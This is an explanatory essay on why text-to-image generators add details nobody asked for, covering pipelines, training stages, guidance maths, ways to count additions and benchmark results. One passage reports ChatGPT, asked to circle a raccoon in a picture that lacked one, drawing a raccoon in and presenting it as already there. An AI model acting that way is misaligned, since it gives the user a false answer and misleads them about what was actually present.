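# Why image generators add things nobody asked for, and what this shows about their learned taste

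## How a prompt becomes a picture

A text-to-image generator is a program that takes a written description, called the prompt, and produces a picture to match it. ChatGPT and other assistants include such generators, and companies such as Krea offer them as tools for creative work. Their pictures often contain additions, which are things the prompt neither asks for nor implies, such as a sunset when the prompt asks only for a beach, or a rider when it asks only for a horse. Additions can enter at several points, some long before the user types anything, so it helps to know how generators work and how developers train them.

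In April 2026, a few days after OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0, a Twitter user named Scott asked it for a picture of a horse riding an astronaut, the astronaut riding a pelican and the pelican riding a bicycle. His prompt added that the scene "looks very chaotic" but that they all just manage to balance. The picture shows the whole stack on a dirt track, with a road sign in the background that reads "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports that the model added the sign unprompted, though he does not explain how he checked. The full prompt, which he reprints, does not mention a sign or any lettering. It also does not mention the police car, pizza slice, drinks can or cowboy hat that appear in the picture. The phrase "very chaotic" may partly account for the flying pizza, but it is harder to see how it accounts for the joke on the sign. A single picture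 cannot show how often the model makes such additions.

The additions need not be random. In September, Willison gave the next version of the model a chart about OpenAI's internal use of coding agents and asked it to add a raccoon scientist studying it (*Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, 2026). The model drew the raccoon with a mug bearing the OpenAI logo and three books titled "AI AGENTS", "SOFTWARE ENGINEERING" and "PRODUCTIVITY". Willison hadn't asked for books, but their titles suit the chart.

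Some unrequested content is unavoidable. The sentence "we walked to a beach" is complete without any weather, but a picture of a beach has to show some. A square picture 1,024 pixels on a side has just over a million pixels, and every one needs a colour, so the sky has to be blue or grey or orange, and the light has to come from somewhere and suit some time of day. A system's default is what it draws when the prompt leaves a choice open. A sunset is one way to fill in the sky and light, which the picture had to show somehow. The road sign was optional, since the background would have been fine without it.

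### From the words to the pixels

When a user types "a beach" into a current system, the words may go first to a prompt rewriter, a language model that expands the prompt before the image model gets it. The Qwen team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a generator from the Chinese company Alibaba that includes such a rewriter. The team trained it to supply the details of lighting, texture, layout and background that short prompts leave out. Lee, Millon and colleagues explain in *Krea 2 Technical Report* that they use a rewriter because their image model learned mainly from long, detailed captions, while real prompts are "often short, conversational, and underspecified". For "a beach" a rewriter might produce "a wide sandy beach at golden hour, warm light on wet sand" (an invented example). The image model then has an explicit instruction to draw a sunset, though the user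 never wrote one.

Something similar may have happened with the road sign. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the model has an optional thinking mode that can "turn a basic prompt into a well-researched and thought-through final image". Willison does not say in his note whether Scott had this mode on.

The text encoder, itself a model, then converts the words into lists of numbers for the image model to work from. Qwen-Image-2.0 and Krea 2 both use Qwen3-VL, a language model that also handles images. The Qwen team keeps the encoder frozen, meaning it does not change while the image model is trained. The numbers for "beach" therefore reflect whatever Qwen3-VL learned about beaches in its own earlier training, so the encoder may be a source of associations, though one that is rather hard to inspect.

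In most systems with detailed public reports, the image model is a diffusion model or a close relative. It starts from random noise and turns it, in steps, into a compressed version of the picture, which a separate decoder converts to pixels. Qwen-Image-2.0 compresses a 1,024-pixel square picture to a 64 by 64 grid with 64 numbers at each position, about a twelfth as many numbers as the full picture has.

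To train such a model, developers take the compressed version $x$ of a real picture and random noise $\varepsilon$ of the same size, and mix the two in a proportion $t$ between 0 and 1:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x + t\,\varepsilon$$

The model receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and the encoded caption, and predicts $\varepsilon - x$, the direction from the picture to the noise. Training minimizes the squared error of this prediction. To generate a picture, the program starts at $t = 1$ with pure noise, gets a prediction, moves a little way in the opposite direction, and repeats. The full version of Qwen-Image-2.0 takes 40 steps, and a faster version that the team derived from it takes four.

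The prediction with the smallest squared error is an average over all the training pictures that could have produced the current mixture, given the caption. Near the start, the mixture is almost pure noise and rules out very few pictures, so the first steps head towards what the training pictures of beaches have in common. The noise then tips the process towards a particular kind of beach. Suppose 60 of every 100 training pictures captioned "a beach" had a low sun. A model that had learned the collection exactly would draw a low sun in about 60 of 100 attempts. On this account, the training pictures are enough to explain why a sunset appears when nobody asked for one. Probabilities like these, before any details narrow them down, are the model's prior.

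During these steps most systems also apply guidance, a setting that pushes the picture harder towards the prompt. Lee and colleagues treat it as an optional control during generation. The model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference. The model must also be trained to predict without prompts, so the Qwen team withholds the prompt from a tenth of its training examples. For a beach prompt, guidance exaggerates whatever separates beach pictures from pictures in general. That certainly includes sand, and it also includes sunsets if they are more common in beach pictures than in others.

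Other generators build a picture out of tokens, as a language model builds a text. *ARM* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes one from Fudan University and ByteDance. Its tokenizer translates images into sequences of codes, drawn from about 65,000, and a model with 7 billion parameters predicts each code from the prompt and the codes before it. A diffusion model then turns the finished sequence into pixels in 28 steps, with guidance at both stages. The two families therefore overlap, but they differ in a way that may matter here: a token generator keeps its early codes, and later ones have to agree with them. Once a few codes for orange sky are in place, orange water and dark silhouettes become the likely continuation, so one chance event can bring a whole set of matching details.

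OpenAI's recent models probably belong to this second family. In its addendum to the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI (2025) described that model's image generator as autoregressive (each part is predicted from the parts before it), unlike the older DALL·E, which is a diffusion model. The newsletter Interconnects' best guess is that GPT-4o makes a first pass autoregressively and then hands the result to a diffusion model. OpenAI declined to say what kind of model ChatGPT Images 2.0 is when a journalist asked, according to TechCrunch's *ChatGPT’s new Images 2.0 model is surprisingly good at generating text*.

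### What each stage of training could add

A system can add a sunset without a rule about sunsets in any of these components, because its leanings come mostly from training. Training happens in stages, and each stage can make the system more likely to add things nobody asked for.

An image generator first learns from enormous numbers of captioned images, mostly from the web. *Mage-Flow* (2026) starts with roughly 10 billion image–text pairs and keeps about 1.3 billion after curation. *Lens* (2026) uses about 800 million images, each with a long caption written by GPT-4.1. Training on such collections can be expected to make a model add things that often appear with the subject, such as a rider on a horse or a sunset at a beach. If a photograph shows a beach at dusk but its caption says only "a beach", the model can't learn from that pair that the dusk is optional. A longer caption that mentions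 dusk lets the model associate the orange sky with the word "dusk" rather than with "beach". But a two-word prompt is then an unusual input for a model trained mostly on paragraphs, so Lee and colleagues mix in short and medium captions throughout.

Captions could cause a second kind of addition, in which the model draws something that the prompt mentions only in passing, such as the tiger in "fierce as a tiger". For its fine-tuning data, *LLaDA-Image* (2026) uses a language model to compare captions with their images and remove those that name objects the image lacks. This filtering is sensible, but it leaves pairs in which nearly every object in the text appears in the picture, and a model could learn from them to draw whatever a prompt names. By contrast, some of the Qwen team's captions include background knowledge that the picture does not show.

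A third route at this stage is training partly on the output of older generators, which could pass one system's defaults to the next. Wang and colleagues include a small number of such pictures to widen the range of styles. Lee and colleagues exclude AI-generated images from this first stage entirely, because they found that even a small proportion biased what the model produced.

The next stage selects images for their looks, although in practice it overlaps with the first. Many developers run an aesthetic predictor, a model that gives each image a beauty score, and discard images below a cut-off. *Lens* does this before training starts. The Qwen team filters for "visually appealing samples" later, when training moves up to larger images. A generator trained on the remaining images can be expected to fill in whatever the prompt left open with something attractive. If flat grey beaches score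 badly and are discarded, for example, it would tend to add golden light and a dramatic sky. Filters unrelated to beauty could also skew the collection. One of the nine cleaning steps in *Lens* removes images that are too dark or too bright on average, which could easily exclude a moonlit beach.

Lee and colleagues object to heavy selection of this kind. They argue that a blurred photograph may get a low quality score even when the photographer intended the blur, and they use such scores only to drop extremely poor images. They also claim that many generators have converged on "a narrow set of default aesthetics". They market their own product as different, so this claim needs checking against other evidence. It does show that people who build these systems regard a uniform look as a real effect of training choices.

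The next stage is fine-tuning, which further trains an already capable model on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. *SeFi-Image* (2026) uses around 650,000 images, which must meet minimum scores for aesthetics and composition, among other criteria. The Qwen team trains for about 10,000 steps in this stage, after 950,000 earlier ones, and says the purpose is to improve the aesthetic quality of the pictures. Lee and colleagues likewise want to "further bias the model toward aesthetically desirable directions". This stage is only about one percent of the training steps, but its examples are the most recent the model has learned from, and they all push it in the same direction. The result could be polish nobody requested, such as careful lighting and a tidy composition in a picture the user wanted to look like a snapshot.

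The last stage is training on human votes. People compare or rate pictures, and developers use the results to train a reward model, which scores new pictures in place of the voters. The generator then produces several pictures for one prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. The Qwen team uses separate reward models for beauty, agreement with the prompt, and portraits. The scores don't always come from human votes. Wang and colleagues use OpenAI's o3 model to score pictures, with instructions to inspect objects, attributes and spatial relations. We should expect this stage to encourage any addition that wins comparisons. For example, if voters tend to prefer the funnier of two chaotic pictures, we should expect additions such as a joke on a road sign.

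A reward for agreement with the prompt may not prevent these additions. The Qwen team's version penalises pictures that "omit, misinterpret, or contradict" what the user specified. Adding a sunset when the prompt asks for "a beach" does none of these. Lee and colleagues split each prompt into requirements and check the picture against each one, so an extra object can also pass if it doesn't interfere with any of them. As described, both rewards are much better suited to catching missing things than extra ones.

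Short prompts may also be scarce at this point. The pipeline in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a language model to reject training prompts that are "too short to support a vivid image", which would presumably exclude "A beach". A model trained this way is rewarded on detailed prompts, and what it learns from them carries over to short ones, which leave the most room for additions, without any direct correction.

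We don't know how much of this applies to the road sign. The system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 is about safety, and so is the little it contains on training. For instance, OpenAI trained the thinking mode to turn requests for forbidden images into safe ones. The card doesn't describe which pictures the model learned from or how OpenAI chose them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* has one paragraph on training data, which lists public internet data, material from partners, and contributions from users and human trainers, and refers to "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality". OpenAI does not say whether quality includes beauty, and the card contains nothing about votes. From these documents, nobody outside the company can tell whether the sign came from a rewritten prompt, from joke signs among the training images, or from voters who enjoyed a joke. Detailed evidence on each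 possibility has to come from other systems.

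## What counts as unrequested

Suppose a generator answers the prompt "a beach" with sand, sea, an orange evening sky and a sailing boat. The prompt contains only one noun, so in a loose sense nearly everything in the picture is unrequested. But a user couldn't object to most of it, and a count of additions is useless unless it excludes those details.

The prompt states only the beach. It implies the sand (or pebbles) and the water, because a beach has both. The light and the viewpoint are forced choices, because every picture must have them. Pictures of people involve many more forced choices. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) uses prompts that deliberately leave open details such as gender, age, clothing colour and time of day to study how a diffusion model fills them in. The boat is gratuitous, like the joke road sign behind the horse and the astronaut,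 and is the only thing in the picture that is plainly an addition.

The sunset is harder to classify because nobody asked for it, but the model had to choose some kind of light. In a single picture, evening light is no more of a fault than noon light. It becomes a concern when the model always makes the same choice. If a model drew a low sun in 60 of 100 attempts, as in the earlier invented example, a user who wanted midday would still have a fair chance of getting it within a few tries, but not if the model drew a low sun in all 100.

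A simple instruction may be enough to turn a 60% tendency into a rule. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes an assistant that can ask the user questions before it makes a picture. If an important detail is still open after that, the assistant is told to "fill in the most likely choice". The most likely light over a beach is always the same, so a system that followed this strictly would use that light whenever the user hadn't specified one.

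Users can mention the light, but a request doesn't always overcome a strong default. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,831 sets of three prompts about social stereotypes. In each set, one prompt leaves an attribute open, one asks for the stereotype and one asks for its opposite. When the attribute was open, Alibaba's Qwen-Image drew the stereotype in 52% of pictures and the opposite in 5%. The researchers started with 4,705 sets and kept those where the model already leaned towards the stereotype, so the 52% is not a rate for ordinary prompts.

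The results of explicit requests are more telling. In scenes where all three neutral pictures had shown the stereotype, requests for the stereotype succeeded 97% of the time and requests for the opposite 54%. Of the pictures meant to show the opposite, 31% showed the stereotype instead. For "a woman mover helping with relocation", every sampled picture showed a man. Where the model had no such default, each kind of request succeeded about 38% of the time, so the opposites are not simply harder to draw.

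A single sunset looks unremarkable, so you have to count over many pictures to find out whether an image generator keeps making a forced choice the same way. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for sunsets in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium started out with sunset light in 2.2% of its pictures. They then told another model to revise prompts so that every scene had warm sunset light, and trained Stable Diffusion on the revised prompts. Within five rounds, the share passed 80%.

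### Kasaei and Rohban's taxonomy

*Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (Kasaei and Rohban, 2025) sorts unrequested content into three kinds of hallucination. Object hallucination adds a thing the prompt didn't mention, such as oranges in "a bowl of apples" or a rider on "a horse". Attribute hallucination fills in a property the prompt left open, as when "a doctor" is consistently a man in a white coat, or "a wedding cake" is always tall, tiered and white. Relation hallucination connects things the prompt only lists, so "a man and a dog" becomes a man walking a dog on a leash, and "a child and a book" becomes a child reading. This is a position paper without measurements, so the examples illustrate the categories but don't establish how often any of this happens.

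They also give formal definitions. For objects, let $O$ be the set of objects that the prompt specifies. A set of objects $O'$ in the picture is a hallucination if

$$O' \neq \varnothing \quad\text{and}\quad O' \cap O = \varnothing,$$

in other words, if it has at least one member and none of its members are in the prompt.

Read literally, this definition covers too much. For "a bowl of apples", $O$ contains a bowl and some apples. The table under the bowl and the wall behind it are not in $O$, so they count as hallucinations just as the oranges do. Almost no picture would pass except a cut-out on a blank background.

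The other two definitions exempt whatever the prompt implies, but they still count choices the generator can't avoid as unrequested. A doctor has to wear something, and a man and a dog in one picture have to be near each other or far apart, even if the prompt entails neither. The attribute definition also has an odd gap. It applies only to objects "with no explicit attributes", so if a user asked for "a tall doctor", it wouldn't cover the doctor's sex or coat.

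The examples are better than the formulas. Most of the examples contain a word like "consistently" or "always", which describes a rate over many pictures, whereas the formulas apply to one picture at a time. The rate seems to be what matters for a doctor's sex or a cake's colour, but one picture is enough to count the oranges as unrequested.

A repair is to ask what a competent illustrator would need. Give her the prompt and nothing else, then go through the finished picture element by element. If she could leave an element out, put nothing of its kind in its place, and still have a complete picture of what the prompt describes, then it is an addition. If she could only swap it for something else, such as noon for evening, it is a forced choice, and the fault, if there is one, lies in its rate. If she could do neither, the prompt states or implies it. In symbols, with $E$ for everything in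 the picture, $I$ for what the prompt implies and $F$ for whatever settles the forced choices, the additions are

$$A = E \setminus (O \cup I \cup F).$$

By this test, the table under the bowl is a forced choice, since the bowl has to stand on something, but the oranges are an addition. In the picture of the man and the dog, how close they stand is a forced choice, but the leash is an addition. The doctor's white coat is harder to classify. The doctor needs clothes, and without a coat, a stethoscope or something similar, nobody could tell that the picture shows a doctor.

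Illustrators will also disagree. One who draws for children might think a beach looks unfinished without a boat. In *Evaluating Hallucination in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Scene-Graph based Question-Answering Agent*, Qin, Cheng and colleagues (2024) noticed that models asked for a table also drew chairs and cutlery. They tried to have people mark which extras were unnecessary, but the raters reached no consensus. The illustrator test gives raters a more definite question but does not remove that disagreement, so any count based on it should come with a figure for how often they differed.

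Another approach is to check whether an added detail has a stated reason, rather than whether it is needed. In *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026), one model expands short prompts and a second audits its reasoning, accepting imagined details if they come with a stated reason. This is far more lenient, because a language model can produce a loose reason, such as "beaches look best at dusk", for almost any detail.

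### Three hard cases

If the prompt is "a horse", a rider is fairly easy to classify as an addition, because a horse standing in a field is a complete picture of "a horse". The number of additions is less obvious. The saddle, reins and boots follow from the rider, so it seems fairest to count them and the rider as one addition. If the prompt were "a horse race", the rider would not be an addition.

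If the prompt asks for an empty room, an added chair contradicts it, whereas oranges added beside the apples contradict nothing. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) makes a similar distinction for image captions, which can name an object that is definitely not in the picture or one whose presence nobody can verify from the picture. The chair is worse than the oranges because it is an error as well as an addition. If the prompt were "a room with no chairs", the chair would also be a case of over-realization, the fault that *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026) tests for.

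The third case comes from *Where's the raccoon with the ham radio?* (Willison, 2026). On the day OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0, Willison asked it for a picture in the style of *Where's Waldo?*, the children's books in which readers search a crowd for one figure, in this case a raccoon holding a ham radio. Neither he nor Anthropic's Claude could find the raccoon in the first picture, though a larger version made at a higher quality setting did include one. A Hacker News user called rizaco then gave ChatGPT one of the pictures in which Willison had found no raccoon and asked it to draw a red circle around the animal. ChatGPT returned a picture with a circled raccoon holding a ham radio. Willison checked the original and reports that the raccoon is "definitely not there".

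Whether this raccoon counts as an addition depends on which request we have in mind. The original prompt included a raccoon, so by that standard it was requested but added late. In the second request, the user assumed the raccoon was already there and asked only for a circle. An illustrator can't circle a raccoon that isn't there, so in a sense she would need to draw one, but a competent illustrator would reply that she couldn't find it. The test therefore has to let her answer as well as draw, and by that test the raccoon is an addition. It is also more misleading than a boat added to a beach, because the user asked where something was and got a false answer.

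Unrequested additions are easier to define for edits like this one than for new pictures, because an edit has an original to compare with. Any change outside the instruction is unrequested. *TECCI* (2026), a test of image editing, has its judge list every such change, including changes to lighting, textures and faces. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) uses one list for requested changes that the edit failed to make and another for visible changes outside the instruction, which would include the raccoon.

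### Counting what is missing and what is extra

These two lists correspond to two standard measures, recall and precision. Recall is the share of requested items that appear in the picture. Precision is the share of items in the picture that the user requested. Suppose the prompt is "a cup, a spoon and an apple" and the picture shows all three, plus an orange and a napkin (again an invented example). Then

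$$\text{recall} = \frac{3}{3} = 1, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{3}{5} = 0.6.$$

Most tests of image generators measure something like recall. *TIFA* (2023) comes with about 4,000 prompts and 25,000 questions about the elements in them, such as whether there is a spoon. *What Makes a Scene?* (2024) calls two of its measures ObjectRecall and RelationRecall. Such tests don't penalize additions like the orange and the napkin, or even a whole kitchen. A crude version could even reward over-realization by giving credit for drawing a tiger when the prompt says "fierce as a tiger". It would also rate the picture with the inserted raccoon above the original, because the first prompt asked for a raccoon.

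Kasaei and Rohban make the same complaint about existing tests. They call checks on requested items a "lower bound" and checks on extras an "upper bound". The terms are loose, because two bounds should enclose a single quantity. These checks measure separate things, so a picture can score well on one and badly on the other.

Precision means little without a rule for counting forced choices. If the cup stands on a table in front of a wall and we count both, precision drops from 3/5 to 3/7 for the same picture. Precision also depends on the length of the prompt. Two extras give 3/5 when the user asked for three things and 10/12 when the user asked for ten, so the number of additions per picture is often easier to interpret. On its own, precision also favours bare pictures, since a lone apple on a white background has perfect precision even though the cup and spoon are missing.

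Added objects are easier to identify in captions than in generated images. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* describes a measure called CHAIR, which compares the objects a caption names with those in the picture. A list of the objects in a picture can be nearly complete, so an object that the caption names but the list omits is probably a mistake. But a prompt never lists everything the picture may contain, so checking a generated picture against its prompt in the same way would flag even a floor that the prompt didn't mention.

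Both terms have another meaning in this field. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) uses "precision" to mean the fraction of generated pictures that fall within the estimated range of real ones. A model that put a rider on every horse could score very well on that measure, since many real horses have riders.

### What the tests have found

A test with "hallucination" in its name may not count additions. *InfiHall-Bench* (Qiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for content that contradicts or omits an explicit requirement, so a missing apple is a hallucination but an extra orange isn't. Kasaei and Rohban use the word in nearly the opposite way.

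Qin and colleagues tried to count both. They made 12,000 pictures from 1,000 prompts with three versions of Stable Diffusion. One program finds the objects in a picture, and another describes their colours, shapes, textures and relations. The results go into a scene graph, which links each object to its attributes and to other objects. A language model uses the graph to answer questions drawn from the prompt, and wrong answers count as errors.

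The method's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.76 to 0.81 for missing objects. For extraneous objects it was 0.33 to 0.45, the lowest of the four error types, although the paper lists extraneous objects among the method's strengths. The design may be part of the reason, because questions about a cat and a sofa are unlikely to reveal an extra lamp. The raters' disagreement over extras probably also lowered the scores.

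Human raters in the same work penalize additions only slightly. On their seven-point scale, a picture that matches its prompt perfectly gets 7, one with unmentioned objects gets 6, and one with a missing object gets 3 or lower. Each picture gets a single score, so an addition affects it only if nothing more serious is wrong.

Lim, Choi and Shim (2024), in *Evaluating Image Hallucination in Text-to-Image Generation with Question-Answering*, looked for false content instead. Their test, I-HallA, has 200 prompts based on science and history textbooks. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote five multiple-choice questions for each, with people checking them, about facts that a correct picture should show even if the prompt doesn't mention them, such as the number of hydrogen atoms in a molecule. GPT-4o then looked at each generated picture and answered the questions. The score is the share of answers that were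 right:

| Pictures | Science | History |
|---|---|---|
| Four versions of Stable Diffusion | 0.31–0.40 | 0.53–0.58 |
| DALL·E 3 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Factual reference images, mostly textbook figures | 0.86 | 0.87 |

For each prompt and model, ten participants looked at ten pictures and chose the one with the most obvious falsehoods, so the generated pictures were not typical. GPT-4o's scores correlate with people's at 0.95, but this was measured on only ten images.

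I-HallA detects an addition only if it is false and one of the test's questions covers it. Invented decorations on a prehistoric pot could lower a generator's score, but a sunset behind the pot probably wouldn't. The test is also dated. *Open Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Factual Image Generation* (2025) applied it to newer generators and says that strong models already know most of what it covers.

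*Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) counts additions as a separate type of error. It tested four commercial systems on the same 48 prompts, which were long descriptions of real photographs. For each picture, GPT-5.4-Pro listed what should be there and what might have gone wrong, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged each item. One of the error codes means "An unrequested element was invented." Gemini 3 Pro Image received it 9 times, Ideogram 3.0 12 times and Hunyuan 3.0 15 times, which ranges from about one for every five pictures to one for every three. It was not among the three most frequent errors for the fourth system, FLUX.2, whose third most frequent error occurred 7 times. In one picture by Gemini 3 Pro Image, of a swimming competition, extra swimmers stand on the deck.

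In this scoring, an image loses points for an addition, though usually fewer than for a missing item. For a prompt about a car-shaped mailbox, FLUX.2 lost 5 points for extraneous objects and didn't earn another 10 because the mailbox didn't look like a car.

The counts are rough. The three researchers work for a company, Perle, and did not check the verdicts against human ones. The judge comes from the same family as one of the systems it judged. Each picture got at most one general item for extraneous objects, so five stray objects could count the same as one. The prompts were the 48 most demanding of about 7,000. They were full of exact counts and lettering, which left a system far fewer gaps to fill than a short prompt like "a beach", where the rate of additions could be quite different.

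## Associations learned from captioned images

Several people make choices about a photograph of a beach before a model is trained on it. The photographer went out in the evening, perhaps for the light, and didn't take pictures on grey mornings. Someone chose that photograph for a website over a dozen duller ones from the same trip. Whoever captioned it wrote only "beach", since anyone looking at the picture could see the sunset. The model gets only the picture and the word, so it learns to associate "beach" with anything that regularly appears in pictures with that caption, whether beaches really have it or people just like to photograph it.

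In a hypothetical collection of 100,000 images, 5,000 (5%) show a sunset. The caption "beach" appears on 12% of the sunset images (600) and 2% of the others (1,900). Sunsets therefore make up 600 of the 2,500 images captioned "beach", or 24%. That is almost five times their share of the whole collection, though about three quarters of the beach images show some other light.

Different captions would change this share even if the pictures stayed the same. If people had written "beach at sunset" on 400 of those 600 images, only 200 of the remaining 2,100 "beach" pictures would be sunsets, or about 10%. So a word becomes associated with whatever people leave out of captions, which is mostly what seems too obvious to mention. People probably mention a sunset more often than they mention the water around a duck, so we should expect "a duck" to produce water more reliably than "a beach" produces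 a sunset.

### How guidance strengthens an association

Guidance would change the 24% share of sunsets in the invented collection. The usual method, which Ho and Salimans introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), applies this formula at each step:

$$\hat v = v(\varnothing) + w\,\big(v(c) - v(\varnothing)\big)$$

Here $v(c)$ is the prediction with the prompt $c$, $v(\varnothing)$ is the prediction without it, and $w$ is the strength of the guidance. At $w = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and at $w = 2$ the prompt makes twice as much difference. (Some papers count from 0 instead, so their settings are one lower.)

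Guidance can improve pictures a great deal. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives the example of DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model that draws objects from a fixed list of categories. Its FID, a measure of the statistical distance between a set of generated pictures and real ones (lower is better), fell from 9.62 without guidance to 2.27 at a guidance strength of 1.5.

Ideally, guidance would make the model draw each picture $x$ with a probability proportional to

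$$p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^{w},$$

where $p(x)$ is how common the picture is in general and $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that such a picture has the caption $c$. This follows from Bayes' rule. The difference between the two predictions points towards pictures for which the caption is more probable, and multiplying that difference by $w$ amounts to raising the caption's probability to the power $w$. In the invented collection, the sunset share rises quickly:

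| $w$ | Weight of sunset images | Weight of all other images | Sunset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 × 0.12 = 0.006 | 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019 | 24% |
| 2 | 0.05 × 0.12² = 0.00072 | 0.95 × 0.02² = 0.00038 | 65% |
| 3 | 0.05 × 0.12³ = 0.0000864 | 0.95 × 0.02³ = 0.0000076 | 92% |

A sunset image is six times as likely as another image to have the caption "beach", so each increase of 1 in $w$ multiplies the odds of a sunset by six.

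Pictures without a sunset make up 76% of the beach pictures at $w = 1$ but only 8% at $w = 3$. Guidance amplifies features that are more common with the caption than without it, and a feature can be very frequent without meeting that condition. If half of all images had clouds, and cloudy images were just as likely as clear ones to have the caption "beach", clouds would appear in 50% of the beach pictures at any guidance setting.

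Captions that leave things out therefore have a larger effect when guidance is on. With the fuller captions described above, a sunset image would be only twice as likely as another image to be captioned just "beach". The sunset share at $w = 3$ would then be about 30% instead of 92%, even though the photographs in the collection were the same.

Real generators follow this ideal only roughly. As *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) recounts, Bradley and Nakkiran showed in 2024 that two standard ways of running a guided model produce different distributions, and neither matches the ideal. *What does guidance do?* (2024) mentions earlier papers that had reached the same conclusion informally.

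The reason is that guidance acts on pictures that are still partly noise. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) works this out in full. Suppose a half-finished picture is equally likely to become a sunset or something else. At $w = 2$, the ideal would be to square the two caption probabilities and then average them, which gives (0.12² + 0.02²)/2 = 0.0074. Guidance in effect averages first and then squares, which gives 0.07² = 0.0049. Pictures that could still go either way get too little weight compared with those whose outcome is settled, and these errors can add up over the steps. The direction of the change is therefore more trustworthy than the percentages in the table.

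Stronger guidance also tends to reduce variety and oversaturate colours, according to *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026). Oversaturation alone might make an evening sky more orange.

### Objects that come with a word

If a word brings unmentioned things with it, changing that word should change parts of the picture that the prompt doesn't describe. Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested this with gender in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*. They took about 73,000 prompts, mostly captions of real images that mention a person, and gave each a neutral, a masculine and a feminine wording, such as "a person playing an instrument", "a man playing an instrument" and "a woman playing an instrument". They ran these through three early versions of Stable Diffusion, using the same starting noise for all three wordings so that only the one word differed. They then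 used a detection program to list the objects in the pictures.

For each object they calculated what share of its appearances in the men's and women's pictures came from the men's:

$$\text{bias score} = \frac{\text{appearances with men}}{\text{appearances with men} + \text{appearances with women}}$$

The score is 0.5 for an object that appears equally often with "man" and "woman" in the prompt. With captions from one collection, Stable Diffusion 2.0 scored 0.91 for a baseball team and 0.86 for a golfer, but 0.31 for a child and 0.22 for a salad. The salad score means that salads appeared about three and a half times as often when the prompt said "woman" as when it said "man".

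Wu and colleagues then separated the objects that the prompt names from those it doesn't. For "young women having a picnic at the park during daytime", the pictures included a basket, a platter and a blanket, none of which the prompt named. The model's attention maps record how strongly each word affects each part of a picture, and they showed that these objects overlapped with the area that "picnic" influenced. The grass was also unnamed, but no single word accounted for it. Both kinds of unnamed object differed significantly between men and women in every collection of prompts, while most collections showed no significant difference for named objects.

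This is good evidence that the words in a prompt affect what the model adds. The contrast with named objects is a little less certain because some of them were rarer, which made differences harder to detect. In one collection, the most common named object of the main type, a guitar, appeared 240 times, while the most common unnamed one, a shirt, appeared 668 times.

Part of the association may come from the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers before the model draws anything. Its numbers for the neutral prompts were closer to those for the masculine prompts than to those for the feminine ones. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the similarity was 0.931 for masculine prompts and 0.909 for feminine ones, where 1 means identical, but in the two later versions the gap was only 0.002. In the pictures, too, the objects around a "person" were more like those around a "man" than those around a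 "woman". These models date from 2022 and their encoders are much weaker than current ones, so the individual scores may be out of date.

### When an association overrides the prompt

In *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts*, a paper for the 2026 computer-vision conference CVPR, Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues report that when the prompt is "A butterfly is in a bee's hive", the model often draws a butterfly on a flower. They call this a contextual contradiction. A butterfly can be inside a hive, but the model associates butterflies with flowers, which don't fit there, so it draws the flower instead of the hive. The researchers also write that "a duck" almost always produces water, as the argument about captions would predict, but they give no count.

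One of their examples is similar to the sunset because it also concerns light. For "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday", the model drew a night scene with a moon. Attention maps for a simpler prompt, "a howling wolf", show the word "howling" acting on the moon as well as on the wolf's mouth. The researchers then began generation with a prompt that replaced the wolf and the bat with a dog and a bird, and switched to the original prompt partway through. This time the model drew a wolf and a bat in daylight. This is stronger evidence than the attention maps because the night disappeared when the researchers replaced the words that seemed to cause it, but it is only one example.

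In the general version of this trick, GPT-4o writes substitute prompts for the early steps. For "A lion is doing a handstand", the image model runs four steps on a man doing a handstand in the park, two on a man in a lion costume, and the remaining 44 on the actual lion. The first six steps can change the outcome because they settle the layout, which later steps can't undo. The light over a beach is probably settled just as early, while the picture is still mostly noise.

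Huberman and colleagues tested the method on two image models, FLUX.1 dev and Stable Diffusion 3, with three sets of prompts. Whoops! has 500 prompts for scenes that defy common sense, Whoops-Hard has 100 of the most difficult of these, and ContraBench has 40 that the researchers chose because they contain contextual contradictions. GPT-4o rated how well each picture matched its prompt, on a scale from 20 to 100:

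| Model | Whoops! | Whoops-Hard | ContraBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 dev | 78.9 | 44.3 | 57.2 |
| FLUX.1 dev with substitute prompts | 85.1 | 62.1 | 66.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 82.6 | 55.7 | 57.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 with substitute prompts | 85.9 | 64.4 | 65.3 |

GPT-4o both wrote the substitutes and rated the results, which could have favoured the method. However, participants in a 61-person study also judged the pictures made with substitutes more accurate than plain FLUX pictures 81% of the time, and more accurate than Stable Diffusion 3 pictures 70% of the time.

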